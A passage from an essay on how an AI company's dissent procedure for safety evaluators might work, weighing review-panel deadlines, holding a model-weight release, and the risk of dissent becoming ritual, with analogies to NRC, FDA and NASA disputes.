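A panel for one trial could work much faster than the NRC did, because the dispute is narrower and the data already exist. The company could give it two weeks and limit it to objections that could change the determination. Whether the release waits for the panel matters more than the deadline. Diablo Canyon kept operating during Peck's case, so the NRC had little reason to hurry. The FDA did not approve eteplirsen until Califf had ruled. If a release has to wait, management has a reason to give the panel what it needs quickly, but also to press for a favourable answer. A short hold is easier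 to justify before a public release of a model's weights, which the company cannot take back, than before a limited test that it can stop at any time.

Managers can also learn to treat dissent procedures as a ritual, recording an objection, thanking the person who made it and proceeding as planned. This danger is harder to remove. Peck, Unger and the two NASA officials all put their objections on record, and all lost. Four people in three well-known disputes are not a reliable guide to how often dissenters succeed, and some of them may have been wrong. But NASA had strong reason to listen to its engineers after Challenger, and in 2003 its managers still turned down requests for images of the damage to Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

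Published figures on the outcomes of objections would make it easier to detect a dissent procedure that has no effect. If dozens of objections over several years never led to even one more trial, staff would have good reason to stop using the procedure, and the evaluator would want to know that before signing an objection.
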